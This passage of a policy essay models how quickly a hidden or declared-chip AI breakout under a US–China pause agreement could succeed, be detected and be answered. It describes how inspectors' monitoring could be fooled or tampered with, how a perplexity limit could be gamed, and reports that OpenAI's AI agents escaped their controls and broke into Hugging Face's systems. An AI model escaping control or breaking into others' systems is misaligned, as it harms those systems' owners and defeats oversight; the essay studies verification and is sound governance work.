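- With 1/200 of the chips, it takes 31.7 × √200 = 448 months, or about 37 years.

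Like the earlier breakout formula, the calculation already allows for AI getting better at research.

The two fractions come from different comparisons. An author of Plan A estimated that a hidden project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading companies had before the deal, while the 1/200 figure is relative to AI research in the whole world. The first is the better guide to an 18-month takeoff, because one leading company would carry out that takeoff with its own chips. Even 14 years may be an overestimate, because Gan's leading company uses only half its chips for capability research and most of the rest for customers, whereas a hidden project has no customers. If the hidden project has 1/30 as many chips as the leader and uses them all for research, it has 1/15 as many research chips, and the time falls to about 10 years.

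This is close to the plan's own estimate, but it is weak confirmation because Gan took the 18-month takeoff from the AI Futures Project. The result also depends heavily on the rule relating chips to research speed. Under the rule in Davidson's calculation, where ten times the chips make takeoff five times faster, the hidden project would need about 36 years with 1/30 of the leader's chips and 137 years with 1/200. That rule makes a hidden project look least dangerous, but it also makes a breakout with declared chips look most dangerous. A cautious government should use the less favourable assumption for each route, even though the two assumptions cannot both be right.

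The chips might also wear out. If breakdowns halved the hidden stock every six years, the project with 1/30 of the chips would need 31 years, and if they halved it every five years, the project would never finish. A hidden project that lasts more than a decade needs replacement chips, which gives inspectors another reason to watch the supply of new ones.

### What would shorten the time

No real project would work in complete isolation. The table changes one assumption at a time and applies Gan's equations to each case. The results show how sensitive the estimate is to each assumption and are not forecasts.

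| Help the project receives | Time with 1/30 of the leader's research chips | Time with 1/200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 years | 37 years |
| Outside algorithms make each chip ten times as productive every decade | 8.5 years | 14.5 years |
| Outside algorithms double each chip's productivity every eight months | 4.1 years | 5.8 years |
| Better chips raise its computing power 1.6 times a year | 6.3 years | 9.7 years |
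| It starts with a stolen model from halfway through takeoff | 3.5 years | 9.0 years |
| The best legal AI does its research from the first day | 3.7 years | 9.5 years |

Algorithmic progress has the largest effect over a long agreement. Training efficiency has historically doubled roughly every eight months. If legal research continued at that pace and a hidden project could use all of it, having 200 times fewer chips than the leader would delay the project by only a few years. The project's size would also matter much less, so inspectors would have to worry about much smaller sites. This case is pessimistic because much of the past gain came from methods that work best with large amounts of computation.

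Better chips help only if the project can obtain them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that performance per watt is rising about 1.6 times a year, and that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. At those rates, the computing power of 500,000 H100s would take about 650 megawatts with today's chips and about 6 megawatts with chips made ten years later. The table's figures assume that a project keeps its power supply constant and replaces its chips continuously. Plan A's joint control of new chips is meant to prevent that replacement. If the control failed, the hidden project would have more chips and would also need less time.

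According to Astral Codex Ten, these two trends may eventually mean that a model that needs a city-sized data centre today will need only the kind of hardware a university has. Countries that don't trust each other could then no longer make a reliable deal, because a few scattered supercomputers would be enough to cheat. This is another reason the planners want to finish before then.

A stolen AI model lets a project skip the research that produced it. In Gan's model, three-quarters of the work in a takeoff goes into the first half of the capability range, because the early AI systems are less useful as researchers. Stealing an AI model from the halfway point would therefore cut a 14-year project to three and a half years. Stealing one from three-quarters of the way would leave 15 months of work.

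Protecting models from a determined state is difficult. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND study of AI security, thinks a national AI project would need the highest of RAND's five security levels to withstand a rival like China. Such a rival could spend years combining hacking with recruited insiders and tampered hardware. Plan A would slow its data centres' network connections so much that sending out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would take decades. But both countries will have models near the permitted ceiling, so a government that wanted one for a hidden project might not have to steal it from its rival. It could try to copy one from its own companies despite the foreign auditors, or keep copies of any models it had before the agreement began.

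A hidden project could use legal AI models without copying them. If it could send its research questions to a model at the top of the range, it would gain Gan's tenfold research speed-up before it had built an equally good model itself. Plan A predicts that monitoring how people use the models would make this very hard. One reader objected that the plan gives precise targets for verifying chips but no comparable figures for how reliably models would refuse forbidden work. If refusals and monitoring often fail, the hidden project's own chip count understates its research capacity, because some of its work is running in declared data centres.

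A hidden project may both start with a model from halfway through takeoff and benefit from algorithms improving at their historical pace. It would then need about two years with 1/30 of the leader's research chips, or a little over three with 1/200. An agreement that relies on hidden projects taking a decade therefore has to protect models and slow algorithmic progress as well as find chips.

### Whether published research would feed a hidden project

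Several readers thought Plan A's publication requirement would help hidden projects. The reader who doubted the ten-year estimate pointed out that a hidden project would see nearly every algorithm discovered along the way. By the mid-2030s, AI close to the level of top experts would also be legal and widespread, so the project might only have to work out the last steps to superintelligence.

The plan's reliance on chips for progress is meant to address this. If legal models improve mainly because companies train them on more chips, most of the improvement stays in the declared data centres. The plan also distinguishes between kinds of algorithmic progress. A small project can easily copy a new model design from a paper, but would find it much harder to use huge libraries of training tasks, software tuned to particular hardware, or methods that work only at large scale.

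This is a good answer for ordinary progress. One reader largely shared the planners' doubt that a small laboratory could reach superintelligence without vast computing power, and estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. The work by Gundlach and colleagues on the transformer also supports this answer. It is less convincing for techniques that the agreement bans. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader asked what would stop a hidden project from recreating them. Since researchers would publish the techniques before the ban, the project might not need to rediscover them.

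A fundamentally more efficient way of building AI would be even more dangerous. One critic of *AI 2040* thinks researchers will probably find and publish a learning algorithm that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic would restrict the publication of AI research and limit it to people with security clearance, even if that slowed the whole field. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and the safety of new systems.

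The authors consider a sudden breakthrough of this kind unlikely. When a reader suggested that a hidden project might build AI modelled on the brain, one of them answered that people have long tried to think of such designs without success, and that large advances that work far below the frontier's scale have been rare. Past experience supports this, but all the researchers in that period were human. Plan A would put enormous numbers of expert-level AI systems to work during the 2030s, and although it would direct them towards safety, some of what they learned could make AI cheaper to build. Another reader suggested that the plan's main tripwire should be whether frontier AI still needs vast computing power. That seems sensible, because if it no longer did, the hidden project's time could fall from years to months without any more chips.

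A hidden project would progress more slowly under a halt than under Plan A, because a halt would remove most of the legal research it could copy. But it would also need less progress to get ahead, because its competitors would be weaker. A Plan A author observed that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage while legal AI keeps improving. If everyone else had stopped, the same project might slowly make its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be close to automating AI research by 2040.

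### How much warning each route leaves

A breakout with declared chips could take a year at the start of a pause, but only weeks once chips have accumulated. Inspectors would have to notice it quickly, and they may, because they are already at the sites. A hidden project gives them much more time, but nobody is watching its site, so detection could also take years. If the project needs 14 years and inspectors find it after five, the other side still has nine years of warning. If algorithms from outside the project cut the 14 years to four, inspectors who took five years to find it would find it only after it had succeeded.

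The other side would also struggle to tell how much warning time it had left. In the 14-year case, the project takes about 11 years to get halfway through the capability range and then another three and a half to finish. Analysts who discovered it at the halfway point and expected steady progress would think they had another 11 years.

A violator could also combine the routes by doing the early research in secret and then moving to its declared chips. Suppose its declared stock has grown to 100 times what the leader had at the start of takeoff. Under Gan's rule, its research would then go ten times as fast. Running the whole takeoff on those chips would take a little over three months. If a hidden project had got halfway, the rest would take about three weeks. Inspectors at the declared sites would see only those last three weeks, however many years the hidden project had been running.

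## Estimating how soon a violation would be noticed

No government can know in advance how long a violation will stay secret. An inspector might notice it in the first week, or everyone might miss it for ten years. It therefore makes sense to treat the detection delay as a probability distribution, and to estimate how likely the other side is to find the violation while it still has time to respond.

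### The chance of finding a violation in time

Gan describes monitoring with a single number, m, the expected number of findings per month while a violation continues. If findings arrive at random, the chance that none arrives in w months is e^(−mw). The chance of detecting the violation within w months is therefore

P = 1 − e^(−mw)

In Gan's main example, m is 0.0319 findings a month and the response window w is 12 months. The chance of missing a violation during the window is e^(−0.0319 × 12), or 0.68, so the other side has only a 32 per cent chance of finding it in time. The average wait for a finding is 1/m, or about 31 months. Gan chooses this value of m because it is just enough to deter cheating under the model's assumptions, which is a much lower standard than catching most cheats. A government that will accept a chance β of missing the violation needs m to be at least ln(1/β)/w.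 To miss only one violation in ten within 12 months, it needs 0.19 findings a month, six times as many as in Gan's example.

| Expected findings per month | Chance of detection within 1 month | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0319 | 3% | 17% | 32% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 45% | 70% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 95% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.3 | 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

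The same monitoring can be adequate against a hidden project that needs five years and almost worthless against a breakout that takes a month.

The monthly rates of findings from independent sources can be added together. If inspectors contribute 0.1 findings a month and informants 0.05, m is 0.15. But the formula overstates the chance of detection when frequent checks share a weakness, because a violator who can fool a device once can fool it every hour. Suppose a violator has a 20 per cent chance of defeating all the automatic checks, which otherwise raise the alarm within a day, and other sources supply 0.1 findings a month. The chance of missing the violation is then about 0.2 × e^(−0.1w), which is 18 per cent after one month and 6 per cent after a year. Making the automatic checks faster would hardly change either figure.

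The rate may also fall over time. A project that has stayed secret for three years is probably well hidden, so its chance of discovery in the fourth year is lower than it seemed at the start.

### Warnings from declared data centres

The fastest warnings would come from monitoring hardware installed with the AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. A FlexHEG is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the work the operator has declared, and control which other chips the chip connects to. If these processors reported in near real time, the other side might learn of a violation at a declared site within hours.

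The technology is not ready for this use. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, but that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. In *Part III* of a series on FlexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) doubt that existing commercial security hardware would withstand a determined state, because manufacturers design it for lower stakes and rush it to market. They suggest that each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Simpler tools are further along. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that can report roughly where a chip is, but a chip's location does not show what it is computing.

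A violator could also tamper with the devices at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors test a share p of the devices and n are compromised, the chance of picking at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Testing one in a thousand gives a 63 per cent chance if 1,000 devices are compromised, but only a 0.1 per cent chance if one is. Sampling therefore works against a violator who needs thousands of chips for training. It doesn't work against one who wants to smuggle out a finished model, since Aarne and Petrie say this may require compromising only one device.

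Network limits are closer to being usable. Chips training a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering a customer's question send out only a little text. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely but restrict its connection to the rest of the data centre. The group could still serve customers, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical access and only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code. A meter on the connection could show a breach within minutes. However, reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, spends much of its computation generating text. On the network, that part may look much like serving customers.

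Workload checks are slower and more thorough. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors re-run a sample of the declared jobs to see if the results match. They then check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. This accounting has to be very accurate, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use less than 1 per cent of the chip-hours that a site with 100,000 H100s has in a month (about 700,000 out of 72 million, at 40 per cent of peak speed). Re-running jobs also requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

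Inspectors could start work immediately. They would count chips, install cameras and check that nothing left the building, though each visit would also give them an opportunity to spy. If they came every three months and had an even chance of noticing a violation on each visit, they would find 94 per cent of lasting violations within a year. But they would have only about a 12 per cent chance of catching a three-week breakout, such as the one in which a hidden project moves to declared chips for its final stage. Only inspectors who stay at the site, or instruments that report continuously, could be relied on to catch a breakout that short.

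Detection at declared sites has to be fast because a finding is too late once the violator has trained and copied a model. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 500,000 H100s about 58 days, so a monthly inspection could interrupt it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP might finish before even an hourly report could stop it, so for runs this short the hardware has to block unapproved work.

### Warnings about hidden projects

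None of these instruments works on a chip that inspectors have never seen. Scher and Thiergart would look for hidden projects mainly by tracking chips from the factory, and only secondarily by searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips, whereas a violator can spread a training run over many small sites. Even 5,000 chips in one place might be worth monitoring, since several such sites could be used together.

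A chip inventory compares production and sales records with the chips that inspectors can find. Once complete, it could reveal a diversion within months, but completing it would take time. Scher and colleagues propose several ways to locate existing chips and would phase in their agreement. The inventory's margin of error is a bigger problem. The chips that Plan A does not expect to locate would be enough for six hidden projects of the size in its scenario. A violator that diverted chips before the count began might leave no new discrepancy. A discrepancy also would not show where the chips had gone.

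Satellite images can show large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Governments have decades of experience with such images, and construction at a new site might attract attention within months. A data centre inside an existing factory would be much harder to recognise. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, which is a lot for one building but only around a hundredth of one per cent of China's average electricity generation, so analysts would need power data for individual sites rather than national figures. If more efficient chips cut the project's power use, these data would become less useful over a long agreement.

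People can reveal what instruments can't measure, including a project's purpose. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many kinds of violation. Aarne and Petrie say national intelligence agencies would look for cheating and pass what they found to the international body, as they already do with nuclear programmes. Human sources could expose either breakout route, but nobody can control when they would come forward. The United States also could not count on having informants in the right place, because China, according to American press reports, dismantled much of the CIA's network there between 2010 and 2012.

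A hidden project is more likely to be exposed if more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance of exposure that year is then 92 per cent if 500 people know and 22 per cent if 50 do. As AI takes over more of the research, a hidden project needs fewer people, so human sources may become less reliable just as the project becomes more dangerous.

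The table compares the six sources. The reporting times are rough judgements that assume the source works.

| Source | What it observes | Time to a first report | Readiness in 2026 | Route covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors attached to chips | Location, memory, connections and work done | Minutes to hours | Location software exists; secure workload reports still need development | Declared compute |
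| Network and workload checks | Data flows; whether declared jobs match | Minutes for data flows; days to weeks for jobs | Network limits need minor changes; re-running jobs needs a trusted site | Declared compute |
| On-site inspectors | Chips, cabling, records and staff | Days to months | Ready, if governments grant access | Declared compute |
| Chip inventories | Missing or undeclared chips | Months | Possible, but the first count would be slow | Hidden projects and diversion from declared sites |
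| Satellites and power data | Construction, cooling and electricity use | Months to years | Mature, but hard to interpret | Hidden projects, mainly large ones |
| Human sources | Plans, methods and purpose | Days to decades | Mature, but unpredictable | Both |

Most of the fast methods are immature, so an agreement signed in 2026 would have to depend on inspectors and traditional intelligence. Those might be fast enough for a breakout that takes a year, but not for one that takes a few weeks. Researchers from both countries are working on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to examine what the two governments could verify.

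### How long secret nuclear sites stayed hidden

The history of secret nuclear sites is the closest thing to a record of how quickly governments find large hidden projects. The dates are approximate because construction often began quietly and intelligence agencies do not always disclose when they became suspicious.

| Site | Work began | Discovery | Who found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, an enrichment plant in Iran | 2000–2001 | August 2002 | An Iranian exile group made it public; Western agencies may have known earlier | 1–2 years |
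| Fordow, an enrichment plant in Iran | 2006–2007 | 2009 | American, British and French intelligence | 2–3 years |
| Al Kibar, a reactor in Syria | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | Israeli intelligence, using photographs from inside | About 6 years |

IAEA inspectors did not find any of the three sites. Satellite images helped at Fordow and at Al Kibar in Syria, but the Al Kibar building looked unremarkable from above. Photographs from inside it made the case convincing.

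Taking the longer figure in each row gives three discoveries in 11 years of secret work, or about 0.023 a month. At that rate, the other side would have a 24 per cent chance of finding a hidden AI project within a year and a 98 per cent chance within 14 years, the time an isolated project might need. If outside algorithms shortened the project to about four years, the chance of finding it before completion would be 67 per cent. Some of those discoveries would still come too late to allow a response.

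Three cases are a very small sample, and they exclude any sites that remain undiscovered. They also exclude slower discoveries, such as Iraq's large programme to enrich uranium with electromagnets, which began in the early 1980s and whose extent inspectors learned only after the 1991 Gulf War. Adding about nine years for Iraq lowers the discovery rate to 0.017 a month and the chance of discovery within four years to 56 per cent. If we count from the start of Iran's secret centrifuge research in the mid-1980s, outsiders took about 17 years to expose its enrichment programme. The start of research may be the better starting point for AI, because a hidden project can begin its forbidden research in an existing building.

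Slow construction also made these discoveries more useful. Outsiders found all three sites before the sites had produced any material for a bomb. A hidden AI project makes progress from its first day, so a delay of two or three years in detecting it could harm the other side much more.

Detection might be faster under an AI agreement, because the United States and China would both devote large intelligence agencies to it, and neither Iran nor Syria had to account for a worldwide stock of chips. But the United States and China are also much larger, have far more industrial buildings to search, and are better at keeping secrets. The nuclear detection rate seems a reasonable starting point for a hidden project, and a government could raise that rate once inspectors had shown that the chip inventory worked.

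### Ambiguous evidence and false alarms

When radar detects a missile launch, it detects the dangerous act itself, and other instruments can check the result within minutes. But an AI breakout may show up only as unexplained chip-hours, unusual network traffic or a sudden improvement in a company's models. Experts would then have to judge whether the evidence amounted to a violation, and the accused government's experts would disagree.

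Physical evidence has caused similar disputes. In 2001, American intelligence obtained some of the high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had ordered. CIA analysts believed they were for uranium centrifuges, while centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were better suited to rockets. The specialists were right, but the US government still used the tubes to argue for the 2003 invasion. In an earlier case that ended better, American intelligence suspected in 1998 that North Korea was hiding a nuclear facility underground at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, American inspectors visited in May 1999 and found empty tunnels.

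Evidence about AI research can be unclear even when the company being examined cooperates. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave outside evaluators extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Inspectors under an agreement might have to persuade a sceptical public, or a third country, with similar gaps in the evidence they could share.

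METR was judging a matter of degree, which is harder than checking whether a training run exceeded a fixed limit. Ambiguity is therefore a smaller problem for an agreement that counts chips and computation than for one that limits capability.

One suspicious sign is rarely enough to conclude that a rival is cheating. Suppose a government believes there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is cheating. A certain sign appears in 80 per cent of cases where a rival cheats and in 10 per cent of cases where it complies. In 100 such situations, the sign would appear in 8 of the 10 that involve cheating and 9 of the 90 that do not. A government that sees the sign should therefore put the chance of cheating at 8 in 17, or 47 per cent. A second, independent sign of equal quality would raise this to 88 per cent, so the detection delay includes the time needed to get that second sign.

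Frequent monitoring makes the problem worse. If automatic checks cover 1,000 sites every day and each check has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, they would produce about 36 false alarms a year. A fast second check, such as a site visit within two days, would remove false alarms without making the instruments less sensitive. This is better than requiring stronger evidence before reporting any violation, which would delay reports of real ones. Gan's formula leaves out false alarms because every finding in the model is true and public. A government using the formula should count only findings strong enough for it to act on, which may be far fewer than the alarms its instruments raise.

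### Perplexity as an agreed yardstick

The two sides would have less to argue about if they shared a measure of AI capability. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity is e^L, where L is a model's average pretraining loss per token (a word or part of a word). A model with a perplexity of 4 is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones, so lower perplexity is better.

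Pachocki wants AI companies to set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). These proposals are for companies, but governments could write a similar limit into an agreement with a rising ceiling. Inspectors could quickly measure a model's perplexity on fresh text, without needing a panel of experts to judge how clever the model was.

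Perplexity is hard to compare between models because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.5. Both have a total loss of 500, so they predict the passage equally well, but their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem, but it would not remove the effect of training data. That effect could be large between American and Chinese models, since a model trained mainly on Chinese text would probably do worse on an English test than its general ability would suggest.

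Perplexity also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that OpenAI's published record shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the similar example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

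Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and offers to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. In Lorica's summary of Anthropic's objections, such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. In an agreement between rivals, finding better methods during the wait would be a lawful way to prepare for a breakout.

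A violator could also cheat on the perplexity test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would give almost no probability to any word containing that letter, so it would score badly on ordinary text while remaining just as useful for research. They still support including a perplexity limit alongside other measures, though they think other ways of slowing development would be better.

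Perplexity would be most useful as an early warning at declared sites. Inspectors who watched the loss during an approved training run could see it approaching the limit before the run ended, early enough to stop the developer from copying the finished model. A score within the limit would be only weak evidence of compliance, because reinforcement learning or deliberate cheating could make it misleading. The test would also not find hidden projects, because their developers would not submit their models.

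Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three other measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and check such figures. The division of computing power seems the most useful measure for a US–China agreement. In a breakout with declared compute, the violator would first move chips from serving customers to research, so inspectors could notice the change before there was a new model to test.

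## Estimating how long a response takes

A government that catches its rival cheating still has to respond. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, pressed this point when Washington was preoccupied with detecting secret nuclear tests. In January 1961, he asked in *Foreign Affairs*, "After detection—what?" Iklé (1960) had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection does not deter a violator that expects to gain more from cheating than it will lose once caught.

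Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. Restorative measures return the injured country to the position it would have had without an agreement. Punitive measures go further, for example through a military build-up that leaves the violator worse off than before. In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts (2001) explains why Iklé expected restoration alone to deter weakly. In what Iklé called "heads you lose, tails we're even", a violator gains an advantage if it escapes notice and ends up where it would have been anyway if it gets caught.

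Restarting a paused AI programme is a restorative measure, so Iklé's doubt applies to it. Gan's model suggests that it can still deter a country that values the agreement. In Gan's example, mutual compliance is worth 2.5 units to each country, a race is worth 1.0, and an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 to the violator. A violator caught in time ends up in the race, 1.5 units worse off than if it had complied. Iklé's pessimism fits a country that would be almost as happy to race as to comply.

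### Confirming and deciding

Response time is the time the injured government takes to confirm the finding, decide what to do, and act. Confirming means persuading anyone else whose help it needs, such as allies or legislators, and hearing the accused government's explanation. Detection delay already includes the time the injured government itself needs to believe the finding.

Past disputes over arms treaties have taken years. In mid-1983, American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of a violation in January 1984. The Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking satellites, and did not admit the violation until October 1989. In July 2014, the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty on intermediate-range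 missiles prohibited. NATO's members jointly endorsed the finding in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019, after six months' notice.

The United States could tolerate these delays because the Soviet Union gave up the radar before finishing it and the Russian missiles did little to change the nuclear balance. An AI breakout might be over in far less time.

Part of the delay comes from arguments over evidence. The Republican senator Malcolm Wallop, who had advised on strategic arms negotiations, complained that the American debate over Soviet violations had become "quibbling over technical and legalistic trivia". Allies may also distrust the accuser. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and many then doubted that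 Washington could get its evidence right. Roberts adds that some governments probably find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing the violator.

Governments move faster when they can act alone on evidence they find convincing. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962, and a naval blockade was in force eight days later. In 2007, Israel bombed a Syrian reactor about half a year after obtaining photographs of it, without first trying to persuade the United Nations. A week or two therefore seems a reasonable best-case estimate for confirming the evidence and deciding how to respond. Several months is more realistic if the evidence is ambiguous, and a response that depends on a coalition could take years.

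Plan A would shorten the confirming stage by making AI research public. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that data centres would publish logs of their research as it happened, so rival companies and foreign governments could examine the same evidence at once. This would help confirm a breakout at declared sites if the violator did not falsify the logs, but it would not help confirm a finding about a hidden project.

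Carrying out a decision can be much quicker than reaching it, especially for a company that is shutting down its own systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI overhauled its emergency procedures after its AI agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A powerful AI system runs across many computers and has no single off switch, so companies are experimenting with combinations of tools that detect suspicious behaviour, stop individual agents and cut off their computing resources.

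A company controls its machines, so it can use such tools as soon as its managers give the order. A foreign government would have that control only if an agreement provided it, and would still have to decide to use it.

### How the responses compare

The table gives rough judgements of how long each response would take and what it would restore.

| Response | Confirming and deciding | Acting | What it restores |
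|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge through the incident channel | Days | Hours to send a message; weeks or months to arrange a site visit | Nothing directly, though it may clear up a false alarm |
| Sanctions | Months to years | Months to years before they bite | Nothing the violator has already gained |
| Restarting with chips and staff on hand | Weeks to months | Weeks to months | A place in the race, but not the time lost |
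| Restarting after building a data centre | Weeks to months | 4 to 12 months, then time to resume research | The same, later |
| Withholding codes that the violator's chips need | Days to months | Minutes to weeks, depending on how long each code lasts | Roughly the old balance of chips |
| Seizing or destroying data centres | Days to months | Days to weeks | The same, permanently |

Preparation greatly shortens the response time. A government that took a week to confirm a finding, another week to decide what to do and a month to restart its programme would respond in about a month and a half. One that took six months to confirm the finding, three to decide and twelve to build a data centre would need 21 months.

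### Challenges and sanctions

A challenge is the natural first step because it is quick to send and does little harm if the alarm is false. The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September could carry the message within hours. A useful answer would take longer, since the accused government would probably have to admit inspectors. The United States needed months of negotiation before it could inspect the tunnels at Kumchang-ri, which were empty. A guilty government could also use the talks to gain time. The government that sends the challenge should therefore start preparing its other responses at the same time, rather than wait for the talks to fail.

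Iklé thought sanctions would work better against cautious violators than adventurous ones, and expected the injured country to hesitate to impose them if doing so endangered policies it cared about more. He also doubted that world opinion would do a violator lasting harm, because people forget. The record since then is mixed. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said sanctions were instrumental in bringing its leaders to an agreement. But countries that a violation does not threaten have little reason to help. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's.

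Sanctions would work better against a slow hidden project than against a fast breakout, because a project that takes years also needs replacement chips. They would not remove a trained model or the chips already installed. The United States also has less left to threaten, because it already restricts China's access to advanced AI chips.

### Restarting a paused programme

Restarting its own research is an injured government's most dependable response because it needs no one's permission. How long it takes depends on what the government kept during the pause. If its companies still have their chips, researchers and software, they can move computing power from customers back to research within weeks. If the agreement made them close or dismantle data centres, they have to rebuild first.

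According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months to build, and the fastest current plan for a one-gigawatt frontier data centre allows twelve. In Gan's calibration, a cheating follower overtakes the paused leader within twelve months, so a leader that needed twelve months to build would resume too late even if it detected the violation on the first day.

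Finke uses the shorter figure to choose a notice period for withdrawal, meaning how long a country remains bound by an agreement after announcing that it will leave. In Finke's example, NATO's members and China agree to cap the computation used in training, and a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. If it can finish in four months, members should be free to exceed the cap by then, so Finke recommends four months' notice. That is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Finke notes that the period may have to shrink if construction gets faster.

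Four months is a sensible limit for the case Finke describes, but it would be dangerous after a violation. A cheating member already has data centres, so it doesn't have to wait for construction. Two years into Gan's pause, a follower needs 5.74 months to pass the leader. If the leader had to give four months' notice before restarting, it would have less than two months to detect the violation, confirm it and decide. An agreement should let an injured party suspend its obligations as soon as it has established a serious breach, and keep the notice period for withdrawals on other grounds.

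A notice period also gives warning of an open breakout, if the departing country observes it. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, but suspended its withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced again that it was leaving, and claimed that it had to give only one more day's notice. As Finke notes, the United Nations does not recognise this withdrawal as legitimate, but other countries still did not get three months' warning. Even a country that observes the notice period can use it to prepare to race.

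In Gan's model, each extra month spent restarting shortens the period in which the agreement is worthwhile for both countries by roughly four months. That period lasts until month 18.9 of the pause if restarting takes no time, as the main example assumes, until month 14.8 if it takes one month, and until month 10.9 if it takes two. By the same equations, a four-month restart would end it at about month 4. The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but a slower restart would shorten the period under other payoffs too, because it requires more intensive monitoring, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth.

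### When the threat to restart is believable

A violator will also ask whether its rival would really restart. Doing so means joining a race that both governments wanted to avoid, so the injured country might prefer to stay paused and accept second place. According to Gan, restarting is worthwhile if

(1 − p₂) χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) Y

Here p₁ is the probability of catastrophe if only the violator advances, and p₂ is the probability if both countries do. Z is the value of strategic control, and χ is the share of it that the injured country expects from a race. Y is the value the injured country places on survival apart from control. c is the cost of developing AI, and d is the cost of staying paused.

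The left side is the strategic stake that the country recovers by restarting, multiplied by the chance that the country survives. The right side is the extra cost of development plus the extra risk to everything else the country values. In Gan's example, p₁ is 0.2, p₂ is 0.4, χ is one-half, Z is 4, Y is 1, c is 0.8 and d is 0.2. The left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2, and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the country would restart. With the other values unchanged, it would no longer be willing to restart if p₂, the chance of catastrophe in a race, exceeded 53 per cent.

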